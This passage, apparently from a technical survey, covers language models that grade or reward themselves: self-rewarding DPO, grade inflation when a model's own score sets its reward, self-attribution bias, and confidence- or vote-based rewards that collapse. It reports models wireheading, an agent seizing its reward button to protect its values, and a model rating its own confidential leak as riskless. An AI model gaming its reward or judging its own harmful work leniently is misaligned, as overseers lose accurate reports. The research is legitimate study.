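An agent that seizes its reward button doesn't necessarily want reward. Turner quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an agent might take control of the button to stop anyone from changing its values. Whether the agent then rewarded itself or locked the button away would be better evidence of its motive. Leaving the button alone is just as ambiguous if the designers have trained the agent not to tamper, or if it suspects a test. The most informative experiments would compare copies of one agent at different stages of training, to see whether more reinforcement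 learning makes it follow the reward more closely when the reward and the task conflict. Language models suit such experiments well because researchers can tell them in one sentence where their reward comes from.

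## Language models that grade their own answers

An agent controls its reward most directly when it sets the reward itself. This is easy to arrange with a language model, because it can grade the answers it writes, and a training program can use those grades as the reward. How the program uses the grades largely determines whether the answers improve or only the grades do.

### Training on comparisons

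In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained a model that graded its own answers. They started from Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. An earlier version of the model wrote the grading examples, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had.

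The model then went through two rounds of self-grading. In each round, a separate fixed model wrote new prompts, and the model being trained wrote four answers to each. It graded every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5, with points for qualities such as relevance and completeness, and the answer's score was the average of the three grades. For each prompt, the answers with the highest and lowest scores became a training pair, unless those scores were equal.

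The model learned from these pairs by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For a higher-graded answer y⁺ and a lower-graded answer y⁻, it minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))])

Here p is the probability the model now gives an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave that answer before the round, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the higher-graded answer becomes more likely relative to the lower-graded one.

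Only the order of the grades affects this loss. If four answers receive 3.3, 3.7, 4.0 and 4.3, adding half a point to each leaves the training pair unchanged, and giving all four a 5 produces no pair. The loop therefore doesn't reward generous grading, but it does reinforce any feature of an answer that the judge consistently overrates. If the judge gives the longer of two equally good answers an extra half point, every round trains the model to write longer answers, and nothing in the loop limits their length.

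| | Before self-grading | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of pairs | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Mathematics, code and reasoning (out of 10) | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Other subjects (out of 10) | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| Average length of answers | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

The model's answers and its judging both improved, although the self-grading rounds added no new examples of how to grade. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it judged better because it had become better at following instructions in general. But most of the improvement in judging came from the examples filtered by human rankings, which had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-grading added only three points.

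How much the answers improved is unclear, because they more than doubled in length and GPT-4, which decided the win rates, may favour long answers. The researchers compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written them, and their votes agreed with GPT-4's. This gives the win rates some support, though people can favour long answers too. On two tests with fixed correct answers, scores fell slightly over the two rounds, from 60.3% to 57.7% on school mathematics and from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions.

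### Why the gains level off

Yuan and colleagues expected the improvement to level off but stopped too early to see it. In 2024, Tianhao Wu and colleagues reported that self-rewarding training saturates quickly, which they attributed to training the model's answers but not its judgments. So they also had the model compare its own judgments and trained it on the better ones. With this addition, the win rate of a much smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Zhaoyang Wang and colleagues, also in 2024, found that gains can shrink after several rounds in models with about 7 billion parameters, and suspected that bias was building up in the rewards.

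Some levelling off is likely even with an unbiased judge. Early on, four answers might deserve grades of 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the judge can easily tell the best from the worst. After several rounds, four new answers might all deserve between 4.6 and 4.8. If the judge's grades vary by a few tenths from one reading to the next, chance largely decides which answers get the highest and lowest grades, and DPO gives that pair the same weight as a pair graded 5 and 2.

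Having the model judge its own judgments can delay this, but if the model treats a false statement as true, it can approve an answer containing that statement and then rate the approval as correct.

A related limit appears in mathematics, where a judge that can't solve a problem has little basis for choosing among four wrong solutions. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods perform poorly in mathematics, and its method has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole. Yuan and colleagues attributed their small gains in mathematics partly to a lack of math problems among the starting examples, and concluded that their training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

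The theoretical paper *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) defines the self-reward as the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer. The next section covers this signal, which differs from a written grade.

### When the grade is the reward

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, removed the comparison and used whatever grade the model wrote as its reward. They first proved a lemma about when an agent does best by manipulating its reward. It assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that one action, such as writing the top grade, is always available and always earns 1. Honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1.

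An agent that always inflates its grade collects 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1 − γ). An agent that works honestly once gets at most r for that step, and can do no better afterwards than inflate forever. The advantage of inflating now is therefore at least

1/(1 − γ) − [r + γ/(1 − γ)] = 1 − r > 0

If honest work earns r = 0.2, the advantage is at least 0.8, whether the agent plans one step ahead or a thousand. If the agent can do the task perfectly, r is 1 and the lemma no longer applies.

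The experiment used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. An outside program scored the summaries with ROUGE, a measure of how many words they share with a reference summary. The paper calls the outside scores on all three tasks "accuracy".

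| Condition | Does the model grade itself? | What sets the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | Outside score |
| Honest | Yes | Outside score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In each round of the Selfgrade condition, the model wrote an answer and then a grade, and training compared that grade with a running average of earlier rewards. If the average is 0.7 and the model gives itself 0.9, training makes both the answer and the grade more likely, even if the answer is wrong. Once the average reaches 0.95, even a perfect grade is only 0.05 above it, so training can make either only slightly more likely.

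On summarisation, Llama's self-graded reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With outside grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. Africa and Ting measured *grade inflation* as the average grade minus the average accuracy. On summarisation, it reached about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it did not. On film reviews, it was only about 0.20 in the Selfgrade condition. In the Honest condition, it was near zero or negative on both film reviews and arithmetic.

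The difference between tasks fits the lemma, because the advantage 1 − r is largest where honest work gets the least reward. But ROUGE probably exaggerates the inflation on summaries, because it gives a low score to a good summary that uses different words from the reference. A model that gives such a summary 0.7 isn't necessarily overconfident.

The comparison between Honest and Selfgrade is the strongest part of the design, because the two use the same grading prompt and differ only in what sets the reward. By this comparison, the difference in reward accounts for 0.37 of the inflation on summaries. If accuracy in the Honest condition was also about 0.20, the average grade there was 0.75, compared with 0.97 in Selfgrade. Higher grades then account for 0.22 of the 0.37, and lower accuracy in Selfgrade accounts for the other 0.15.

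The rise in grades is much less informative, because the setup almost guarantees it. The model chooses the grade freely, the reward equals the grade, and writing 1 takes no more effort than writing 0.2. Almost any learner would end up writing high grades under these conditions, just as the agent with a delusion box makes its sensors show the highest reward. The experiment confirms that an ordinary training method leads to this exploit within 500 rounds. It doesn't show that the models wanted reward or understood where it came from, because Turner's account, in which reward merely strengthens the behaviour that preceded it, predicts the same rise.

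Nothing about the quality of the answers follows from the lemma, because a good summary graded 1 gets the same reward as nonsense graded 1. Llama mostly stopped doing its task in the Selfgrade condition, but Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while still inflating its grades. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable enough model may treat the task and the grade as two sources of reward. A simpler explanation is that Mistral could already do single-digit arithmetic and nothing in training pushed it to stop answering correctly.

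Africa and Ting conclude that separating the grade from the reward removes the immediate incentive to inflate the grade, at least in models of this size. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even without a reward for doing so, for example because it predicts that people will use them to decide whether to deploy it. Their experiment did not test this.

### Kinder grades for its own work

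A training method that only compares answers avoids the incentive to inflate every grade, but the judge must still rank the answers correctly. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models do this less accurately when an answer appears to be their own. They had models rate the same work in two settings. In the baseline, a user presented the work in a new conversation and asked for a rating. In the other, the work appeared in the conversation as something the model had just written, and the user then asked for a rating.

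This differs from a model's general preference for its own style, which can have a harmless cause if a strong model's answers are better. Here the model rates the same text twice, so quality can't explain a difference in the ratings.

One experiment used real software bugs, for which the project's own tests showed whether a fix worked. Khullar and colleagues measured the AUROC of the model's ratings, which is the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated fixes in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated its own fix in a follow-up, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the fix in one response. The ratings of failed fixes rose most.

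A drop from 0.99 to 0.89 is serious for a self-rewarding loop. If the loop paired a random working fix with a random failed one, the judge would rank the failed fix higher in about 1 pair in 100 before the drop and 11 in 100 after it. Training on those pairs would make the failed fixes more likely.

Some individual ratings changed much more. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 right after leaking the document. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. In another test, models were five times more likely to approve insecure code when it was presented as their own earlier work.

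Telling a model that it wrote the code had little effect on its ratings, which on average stayed within about half a point of each other regardless of who the prompt named as the author. The bias appeared mainly when the model had actually produced the work and the conversation showed it as the model's own. Allowing more reasoning before the rating did not consistently reduce the bias.

This makes the bias easy to miss, because developers often test a judge on a fixed set of examples written by other models or by people. On such code, the follow-up format still scored 0.99. Developers can avoid the bias fairly easily by moving the work into a new conversation before asking for a grade. Yuan and colleagues' grading prompt did something similar by presenting each answer as text for review. In Africa and Ting's experiment, the grade came directly after the model's own answer, which may explain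 part of the inflation in the Honest condition.

Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so it's unclear how large the bias would be in an agent that reviews hours of its own work.

### Judging work that is hard to check

A new conversation removes one source of bias, but it doesn't help a model that can't distinguish good work from bad. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that ability on proposals for AI safety research, which have no known answer to check against. Ten researchers rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was confident and rated one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale.

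Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the others ranged from about 41% up to scores consistent with guessing, which would give 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses can easily score ten points above or below 50%, so the scores are weak evidence of which model is better. But leading on other tests evidently doesn't guarantee a good score on this one.

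The results are also a warning for self-rewarding training, which compares answers to the same prompt. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question raised accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points.

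These two faults would affect training differently. A program can show each pair in both orders and average the results, which largely cancels a preference for whichever proposal comes first. Random errors also tend to cancel over many pairs. If a judge is right 60% of the time and its mistakes are random, 100 pairs give about 60 correct judgments and 40 wrong ones, a net of 20 in the right direction. But if a judge always overrates proposals that stick closely to the question, its errors don't cancel, and more pairs only teach the model to write such proposals.

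The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. They spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. A reader of the online post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

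## Language models rewarded for confidence or agreement

A training program can compute a reward from a language model's own outputs without asking the model to grade them. It can measure how much probability the model gave to the words of its answer, or sample several answers to one question and count how many agree. These signals don't depend on how well the model judges answers, and they don't require known correct answers. But they reward the model for being confident even when its answer is wrong.

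### Measuring confidence and agreement

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each position t, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, pₜ, and then writes one of them, yₜ. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare five rewards, four of which measure confidence. For an answer of n tokens, those four are:

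| Reward | Formula | Probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.99 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/n) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ) | 0 | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| Token-level entropy | −(1/n) Σ H(pₜ) | −0.69 | −0.33 | −0.06 |
| Trajectory-level entropy | (1/n) Σ log pₜ(yₜ) | −0.69 | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Sequence probability | product of all pₜ(yₜ) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |

U is the uniform distribution over the vocabulary, KL measures how far pₜ is from U, and H is the entropy of pₜ. The examples use a one-token answer, a vocabulary of two tokens, and a model that outputs the more likely token. All four rewards rise as the model becomes more confident, and none of the formulas includes the correct answer.

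The fifth is the *majority-vote reward*. The model samples several responses to a question, and the program treats the most common final answer as correct, using it as a pseudo-label. Each response with that answer earns 1, and the others earn 0. If five of eight responses end in 12 and three end in 15, the five earn the reward even if the correct answer is 15. Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced this method in 2025 and called it test-time reinforcement learning, because a model can train this way on the same questions it has to answer.

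### What the vote does to a single problem

Suppose a problem has two possible answers, A and B, and the model gives A with probability p. Training adjusts the *logit*, z = log[p/(1 − p)], which is 0 at p = 0.5 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) derives the average update when the model samples three answers and rewards the majority answer.

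A sampled A earns the reward if at least one of the other two answers is also A, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)². It then raises the logit in proportion to 1 − p. A sampled B earns the reward with probability 1 − p² and lowers the logit in proportion to p. The average update is therefore

F = p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p[1 − p²] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

With a learning rate of 1, the vote on average raises the logit by 0.048 at p = 0.6 and lowers it by 0.048 at p = 0.4, whichever answer is correct.

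| Probability of A | Average update from the vote | Average update from a true label, if A is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.096 | +0.16 |
| 0.4 | −0.048 | +0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +0.25 |
| 0.6 | +0.048 | +0.24 |
| 0.8 | +0.096 | +0.16 |

A true label always pushes the model towards A, while the vote pushes it towards the answer it already prefers. Near p = 0.5, each update makes a small preference about an eighth larger, a loop gain of 1.125. The updates get larger until p reaches about 0.79 and shrink after that. Starting from p = 0.6, about 22 average updates bring p to 0.9.

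He and colleagues prove a more general result, which they call *sharpening*. They start from a standard training objective, the average reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the current policy. If an update fully optimises this objective, the probability of the majority answer changes from p to

p·e^(1/β) / [p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p]

With β = 1, a probability of 0.6 becomes 0.80, then 0.92, then 0.97. The proof assumes that the most common answer stays the same throughout and that every update makes real progress towards it. Under these assumptions, the model ends up giving that answer every time. The responses that lead to it keep their relative probabilities, so training on the vote doesn't make the model prefer a better route to the answer.

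If each update reaches its optimum and the majority answer stays the same, the probability left for other answers is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round. Real training takes one small step per round, so this probability shrinks more slowly. Whether the majority stays the same also depends on the number of samples. With three samples and p = 0.6, answer B wins the majority vote 35% of the time, although the average update still favors A.

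He and colleagues tested the prediction on four mathematics problems, sampling 1,024 responses per round. The most common answers started with 7% to 15% of the votes and had 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps.

In another test, a model was trained separately on each of 25 problems, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred. In the other three, the preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. The outcome depended mostly on whether the response with the highest reward was usually correct.

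Training on one problem can still help with another. He et al. took six problems for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong and trained the model on them one at a time. Its answers to two other problems went from wrong to right. But these were the same two that had improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were unusually favourable test cases.

Sharpening alone would make accuracy level off rather than collapse. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and is right 60% of the time on 70 problems and 30% of the time on 30 other problems, for an overall accuracy of 51%. If each problem sharpens separately, the model ends up always right on the first group and always wrong on the second, so its accuracy rises to 70%. A fall below the starting accuracy needs another explanation.

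### Gains followed by collapse

He and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters that its developers had not yet tuned to follow instructions. They trained it on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, majority-vote training matched or beat training on true answers. Later, the model's answers agreed with one another more and more, but fewer of its rewards matched the true answers, and its test scores fell. This is *collapse*, in which a self-generated reward keeps rising while true performance falls.

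The researchers tried to prevent collapse by varying the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for moving away from the original model and the number of responses per problem. All five rewards still eventually failed under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable settings, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

The rewards failed in different ways, which their formulas help explain. Sequence probability multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, so an answer with ten tokens at probability 0.9 scores 0.35, and one with a hundred scores 0.00003. Models trained on this reward wrote answers that were too short. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, so a model can raise its score by adding predictable text. If it adds 900 repetitive tokens at 0.99 to an answer with 100 tokens at 0.9, its trajectory-level score rises from −0.11 to −0.02. Models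 trained on the entropy rewards repeated themselves. Those trained on self-certainty or majority vote declined most slowly.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained several models on the first three confidence rewards and proved, under simplifying assumptions, that all three reduce the entropy of the model's output. Performance generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined. The researchers also counted how many of Qwen2.5-3B's responses were correct and how many put the answer in the required format. Part of the early gain may come from better formatting.

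| Responses to about 500 problems | Before training | After 20 steps | After 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the required format | 260 | 288 | 261 |
| Correct, in the wrong format | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| All correct responses | 291 | 289 | 261 |

The official score rose after 20 steps because the model had learned to present its answers properly, but the number of correct answers barely changed. A version of the model that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions did not improve on this test. Under self-certainty training, its score fell from 63.6% to 62.1% after 20 steps and to 49.6% after 80.

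Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to the model reconsidering its reasoning less often. Words such as "but", "wait" and "alternatively" tend to appear where the model is uncertain, and rewards for certainty discourage them. Over 80 training steps, the frequency of these words fell by about a third in one model and by more than half in another.

On one algebra problem, a model found the correct remainder, −13x + 3, before training but kept rechecking it until it ran out of space. After 40 training steps, it gave the correct answer concisely. After 80, it added the coefficients 5, 7, −12, −8 and −5 incorrectly and answered −5x + 3 without checking. This example is consistent with the explanation that less checking caused the decline, but less checking could instead be a symptom of it.

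A certainty reward can also make accuracy rise and fall on a single problem, as Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, show with a constructed example. The model's first token determines its answer, which is B, C or W, and only C is correct. The certainty of the text that follows adds 0 to the reward for B, 1 for C and 2 for W. If θ measures the amount of training, the probabilities change like this:

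| θ | B (wrong) | C (correct) | W (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| 3 | 9% | 44% | 47% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% |

Training first moves the model from B to C, the correct answer, because C earns more than B. It then moves the model to W, which earns the most. The model initially chose W only 1% of the time, but once it had, it was very sure of what to write next. He et al. describe all rewards of this kind as strengthening the model's initial preferences, which is too simple a description of this example.

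It is also uncertain whether every model eventually collapses. In He and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200 and Llama-3.1-8B by step 40, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already trained on worked reasoning, kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout the run. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that a model specialised in mathematics was still improving after 80 steps of self-certainty training. These two models might still have failed with longer training.

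He and colleagues use these differences to test whether a model is a good candidate for ordinary reinforcement learning. They record the training step at which the share of correct majority-vote rewards falls below 1%. Among seven models, those that reached this step later also gained more from training on true answers, and the full training used 5.6 times as many tokens as the test. The test needs true answers to determine which rewards are correct, although the majority-vote training doesn't use them and the paper describes the test as not needing them.

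### Why more problems can cause collapse

He and colleagues varied the training set from 32 to 16,384 problems, always training for 600 steps with 32 problems per step. Surprisingly, training was stable with up to 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32, 128 and 512 problems held in three repeated runs.

Training on small sets didn't cause a collapse even when the votes were wrong. The researchers picked 32 problems for which the model's most common answer was incorrect. After 100 steps, none of the votes matched a true answer, but the model's scores on two separate sets of competition problems had improved. Training on the 40 problems from one competition also improved the model's scores without a collapse. He and colleagues suggest that small sets change the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its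 starting point as the one trained on 32.

Ding proposes a mechanism based on a direction that all answers share. In the simplest version, the logit of problem i is

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The parameter uᵢ affects only that problem, while v affects all of them. It could represent a general preference for a certain number or format. The constant λ sets how strongly v affects each logit. With N problems and a learning rate η, the average update is

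change in zᵢ = (η/N)·F(zᵢ) + ηλ²·(average of F over all problems)

Each problem's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training, but v receives a contribution from every problem.

Suppose the model gives A with probability 60% on half the problems and 40% on the other half. The average of F is zero, so v stays where it is. If random variation then shifts every logit by 0.2 towards A, the probabilities rise to about 65% and 45%. The two updates become +0.067 and −0.025, so on average they push v further towards A. If the probabilities had started at 90% and 10%, the same shift would have given updates of +0.064 and −0.080, which on average push v back.

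The shared shift therefore grows while the model is undecided, which for three samples means that p lies between 21% and 79%. Meanwhile, each problem is also sharpening towards its own answer, and once it leaves this range it resists the shared shift. More problems slow this separate sharpening and give the shared shift more time to grow. Ding estimates that collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems,

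N ≈ 2.6/(λ²G), with G = ln(0.096/F)

where 0.096 is the largest value F can take and F is its value at the start. The factor 2.6 comes from simulations. If the model starts out 62% sure of its preferred answers, F = 0.058 and G = 0.51. With λ = 0.1, the critical number is then just over 500. Doubling λ reduces it to roughly a quarter.

In simulations with these settings, the threshold was 536 problems. Above it, the model ended up giving the same answer to every problem, and accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the self-assigned reward approached 1. When the model started out more than 79% confident on every problem, no answers flipped, even in much longer runs. The simulated threshold is close to the one He and colleagues found, but this isn't evidence for the theory, because Ding chose λ rather than measuring it in a language model.

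The stronger evidence comes from a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It read six digits and decided whether the first three had the larger sum. Ding trained it briefly with true labels, then with majority votes. One version was built so that swapping the two halves of the input always reversed its answer, which kept it from developing a general preference for either answer. This version collapsed in none of 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared preference back in, it collapsed in 335 of 336.

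The theory was much worse at predicting which networks would collapse. Across all the versions, its predictions from a network's initial state were right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. For the networks without the forced reversal, the figures were 67% and 81%. One of these networks collapsed in 17 of 42 runs, although the theory predicted that it would be safe.

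Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the two answers equally common overall. This stopped the network from always giving the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network learned an arbitrary rule that produced both answers equally often.

### Why wrong votes can cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue against analysing problems one at a time, but they are more optimistic about majority votes. A training step adds up the updates from a batch of problems and applies the sum to shared parameters. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, each problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong vote therefore does little harm on its own problem, and it matters more whether many wrong votes push the model in the same direction.

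Suppose every update has length 1 and 77 votes in a batch of 256, or 30%, are wrong. If their errors point in random directions, they mostly cancel, leaving a sum of length about √77 ≈ 9. If the true-label updates each have a component of 0.15 in a common direction, those components add up to 256 × 0.15 ≈ 38. In a batch four times as large, the sum of the errors only doubles, while the common signal quadruples. But if all 77 errors point the same way, they add up to 77, about twice the signal, and a larger batch doesn't help.

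Wilson and colleagues compared these directions in five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using the cosine between two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Even two true-label updates computed from different problems had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, because much of each update is specific to its problems. The cosine between majority-vote and true-label updates was almost as high. After correction for the noise from sampling different problems, it was between 0.997 and 1.013 in all five models (the correction can push an estimate slightly above 1).

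The errors were consistent with the argument. In Qwen3-4B-Base, when the majority vote was correct, true-label updates for different problems had an average cosine similarity of 0.022. The errors that majority votes introduced had an average similarity of 0.0004, about the same as updates from random rewards.

The researchers changed some of the true rewards, either at random or by response length, to separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. When changing rewards by length, they marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

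| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Corrected cosine with the true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 10% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Random flips | 31% | 1.04 |
| Flips by length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Mean self-certainty | – | 0.90 |
| Response length alone | – | −0.42 |

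Randomly flipping 30% of rewards did not harm the direction of the update, but it does weaken the update. Flipping each reward with probability ε shrinks the average update to 1 − 2ε of its length, or 40% at ε = 0.3, and makes it noisier. Flipping the same share of rewards by a shared rule made the update point slightly against the true one. Self-certainty also falls short of 1, because it favours the same kind of response on every problem.

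The comparison leaves out problems where every sampled response is wrong. On these problems, true labels produce no update, because no response is better than another, but the vote still rewards the most common wrong answer. Wilson and colleagues could compare the two updates only on problems with both right and wrong responses, which were 164 of the 256 in the main batch. The measured agreement may therefore overstate how closely the two updates match on hard training sets.

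The two kinds of training also weren't equally good, despite the agreement at each step. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with each reward and tested it by majority vote over 64 responses to each of 500 problems. The votes were 74.7% correct before training, 77.2% after majority-vote training and 84.5% after training on true labels. The gap was much smaller for single responses, whose accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with majority-vote training and 26.2 with true labels. In a comparison at step 10, doubling the batch didn't close the gap.

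Sharpening the model's answers to one problem at a time can't explain some of the improvement. Of 66 difficult test problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority answer after the model trained on the votes from other problems. This is about three times as many as the researchers would expect from drawing a new set of samples.

### Comparing the two accounts

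The papers by Ding and by Wilson and colleagues, both from October 2026, do not cite each other. They agree that errors shared between problems matter more than frequent ones, and that a vote's effect on its own problem only partly explains the outcome. But Ding attributes collapse to a shared error that grows, while Wilson and colleagues find that errors mostly cancel.

Timing may explain part of this difference. In Ding's model, the pushes on the shared parameter also cancel at first and the shared error grows from random noise, so a measurement early in training could find almost nothing. Wilson and colleagues followed their models for only 20 steps, whereas He and colleagues' most stable run lasted about 1,000 steps before it collapsed.

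There is slight evidence of such growth. Wilson and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.030 between errors from different training steps, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.400 for true-label updates. The errors also accumulated slightly faster than randomly directed errors would have. This could be the start of a collapse or a small bias that never matters.

Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied problems, because errors could accumulate if a model is repeatedly trained on the same ones. But a model that He and colleagues trained 600 times on each of 32 problems remained stable, while the runs with more varied problems collapsed. One possible reason is that training on a few problems soon stops by itself. Once all the responses to a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so a method that compares each reward with the group's average makes no further update.

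Batch size is another difference. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the common signal starts to dominate in batches of roughly 40 to 50 problems, and they trained on 256 at a time. He and colleagues used 32 in their experiment on dataset size. In Ding's simulations, however, a batch 16 times as large only about doubled the critical number of problems. Settling the question would require tracking the shared errors in a pretrained language model throughout a collapse, with both small and large training sets.

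### A stricter test of confidence

Lu and colleagues tried to make confidence a safer reward without adding outside evidence. They first examined Intuitor, a method that rewards a model only for its mean self-certainty. Between steps 30 and 80 of one run, mean self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while accuracy on held-out problems fell from 73.4% to zero. The mean can rise because the model becomes extremely sure of some tokens, even if it remains unsure of others.

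The researchers sorted the tokens of each response by certainty and trained separate models on different parts of the ranking. Rewarding only the most certain tenth of tokens produced rapid gains, most of which later disappeared. Rewarding only the least certain tenth preserved more of the gain, and accuracy ended at about 60%.

Their method, *Selective Internal Feedback*, uses the whole ranking. It works in four steps:

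1. It excludes responses shorter than 550 tokens.
2. It takes ten groups of 100 tokens from each remaining response, from the most to the least certain, and averages the certainty in each group.
3. One response beats another to the same question if it has the higher average in at least eight of the ten groups.
4. A response earns 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the others, and 0 if it doesn't.

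With eight responses, a winner must beat at least six of the other seven. A response with extremely high certainty in only two or three groups can have the highest mean and still receive no reward. If all the responses to a question receive the same reward, the method skips that question rather than picking a winner from weak evidence.

The next table gives average accuracy on 12 mathematics and science tests. It covers the final version of each model trained with Selective Internal Feedback, but for the other methods it covers the version that did best on held-out problems during training.

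| Model | Before training | Mean self-certainty | Majority vote | Selective Internal Feedback | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 27.1% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 35.6% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 43.7% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

The method beat mean self-certainty on all three models, even though the comparison used the older method's best result during training. It also beat training on true labels on the two Qwen models. Confidence can't contain more information about correctness than the correct answers do, so its advantage over true labels probably comes from other differences, such as which responses each method trains on.

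Several simpler changes did not work as well. Giving a reward of 1 to the two responses with the highest mean certainty raised accuracy to a peak of 75.9%, but accuracy later fell to 6.1%. Randomly discarding up to 40% of the responses did not prevent a severe decline either. In a separate comparison, excluding short responses raised the final accuracy with mean self-certainty from 62.7% to 65.2%, while the full method reached 72.7%. The comparison across the ranking therefore seems to do more than favor longer responses.

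Lu and colleagues tested models with at most 3 billion parameters, and their main training run lasted 115 steps. That was long enough to show an improvement over Intuitor, but He and colleagues' most stable run lasted almost nine times as long before it failed. Lu and colleagues prove that mean self-certainty can lead to collapse, but they do not prove that their new method avoids it. The method compares only responses to the same question. If the model acquires a habit that makes its wrong answers to many questions look certain from start to finish, the method can favor those answers in every comparison.

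## Reward models that read the agent's internal state

The confidence rewards in the previous section use only the probabilities that a model gives its words. To compute those probabilities, the network first builds a latent state z, which can hold information that the words don't show, such as whether the model is unsure of a claim it has just made. A *probe* is a small function that reads such information from z. The simplest kind is a weighted sum, as in the reward models described in the first section:

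r(z) = w·z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + …

Researchers fit a probe's weights to labelled examples, such as true and false claims, and can then use its output as a reward. A probe takes little compute because the network has already computed most of the features the probe uses. The reward predictor in a Dreamer-type agent also reads a latent state. If the internal state comes from the network being trained, each update can change the reward model's input as well as the agent's behaviour.

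### How the reward can rise

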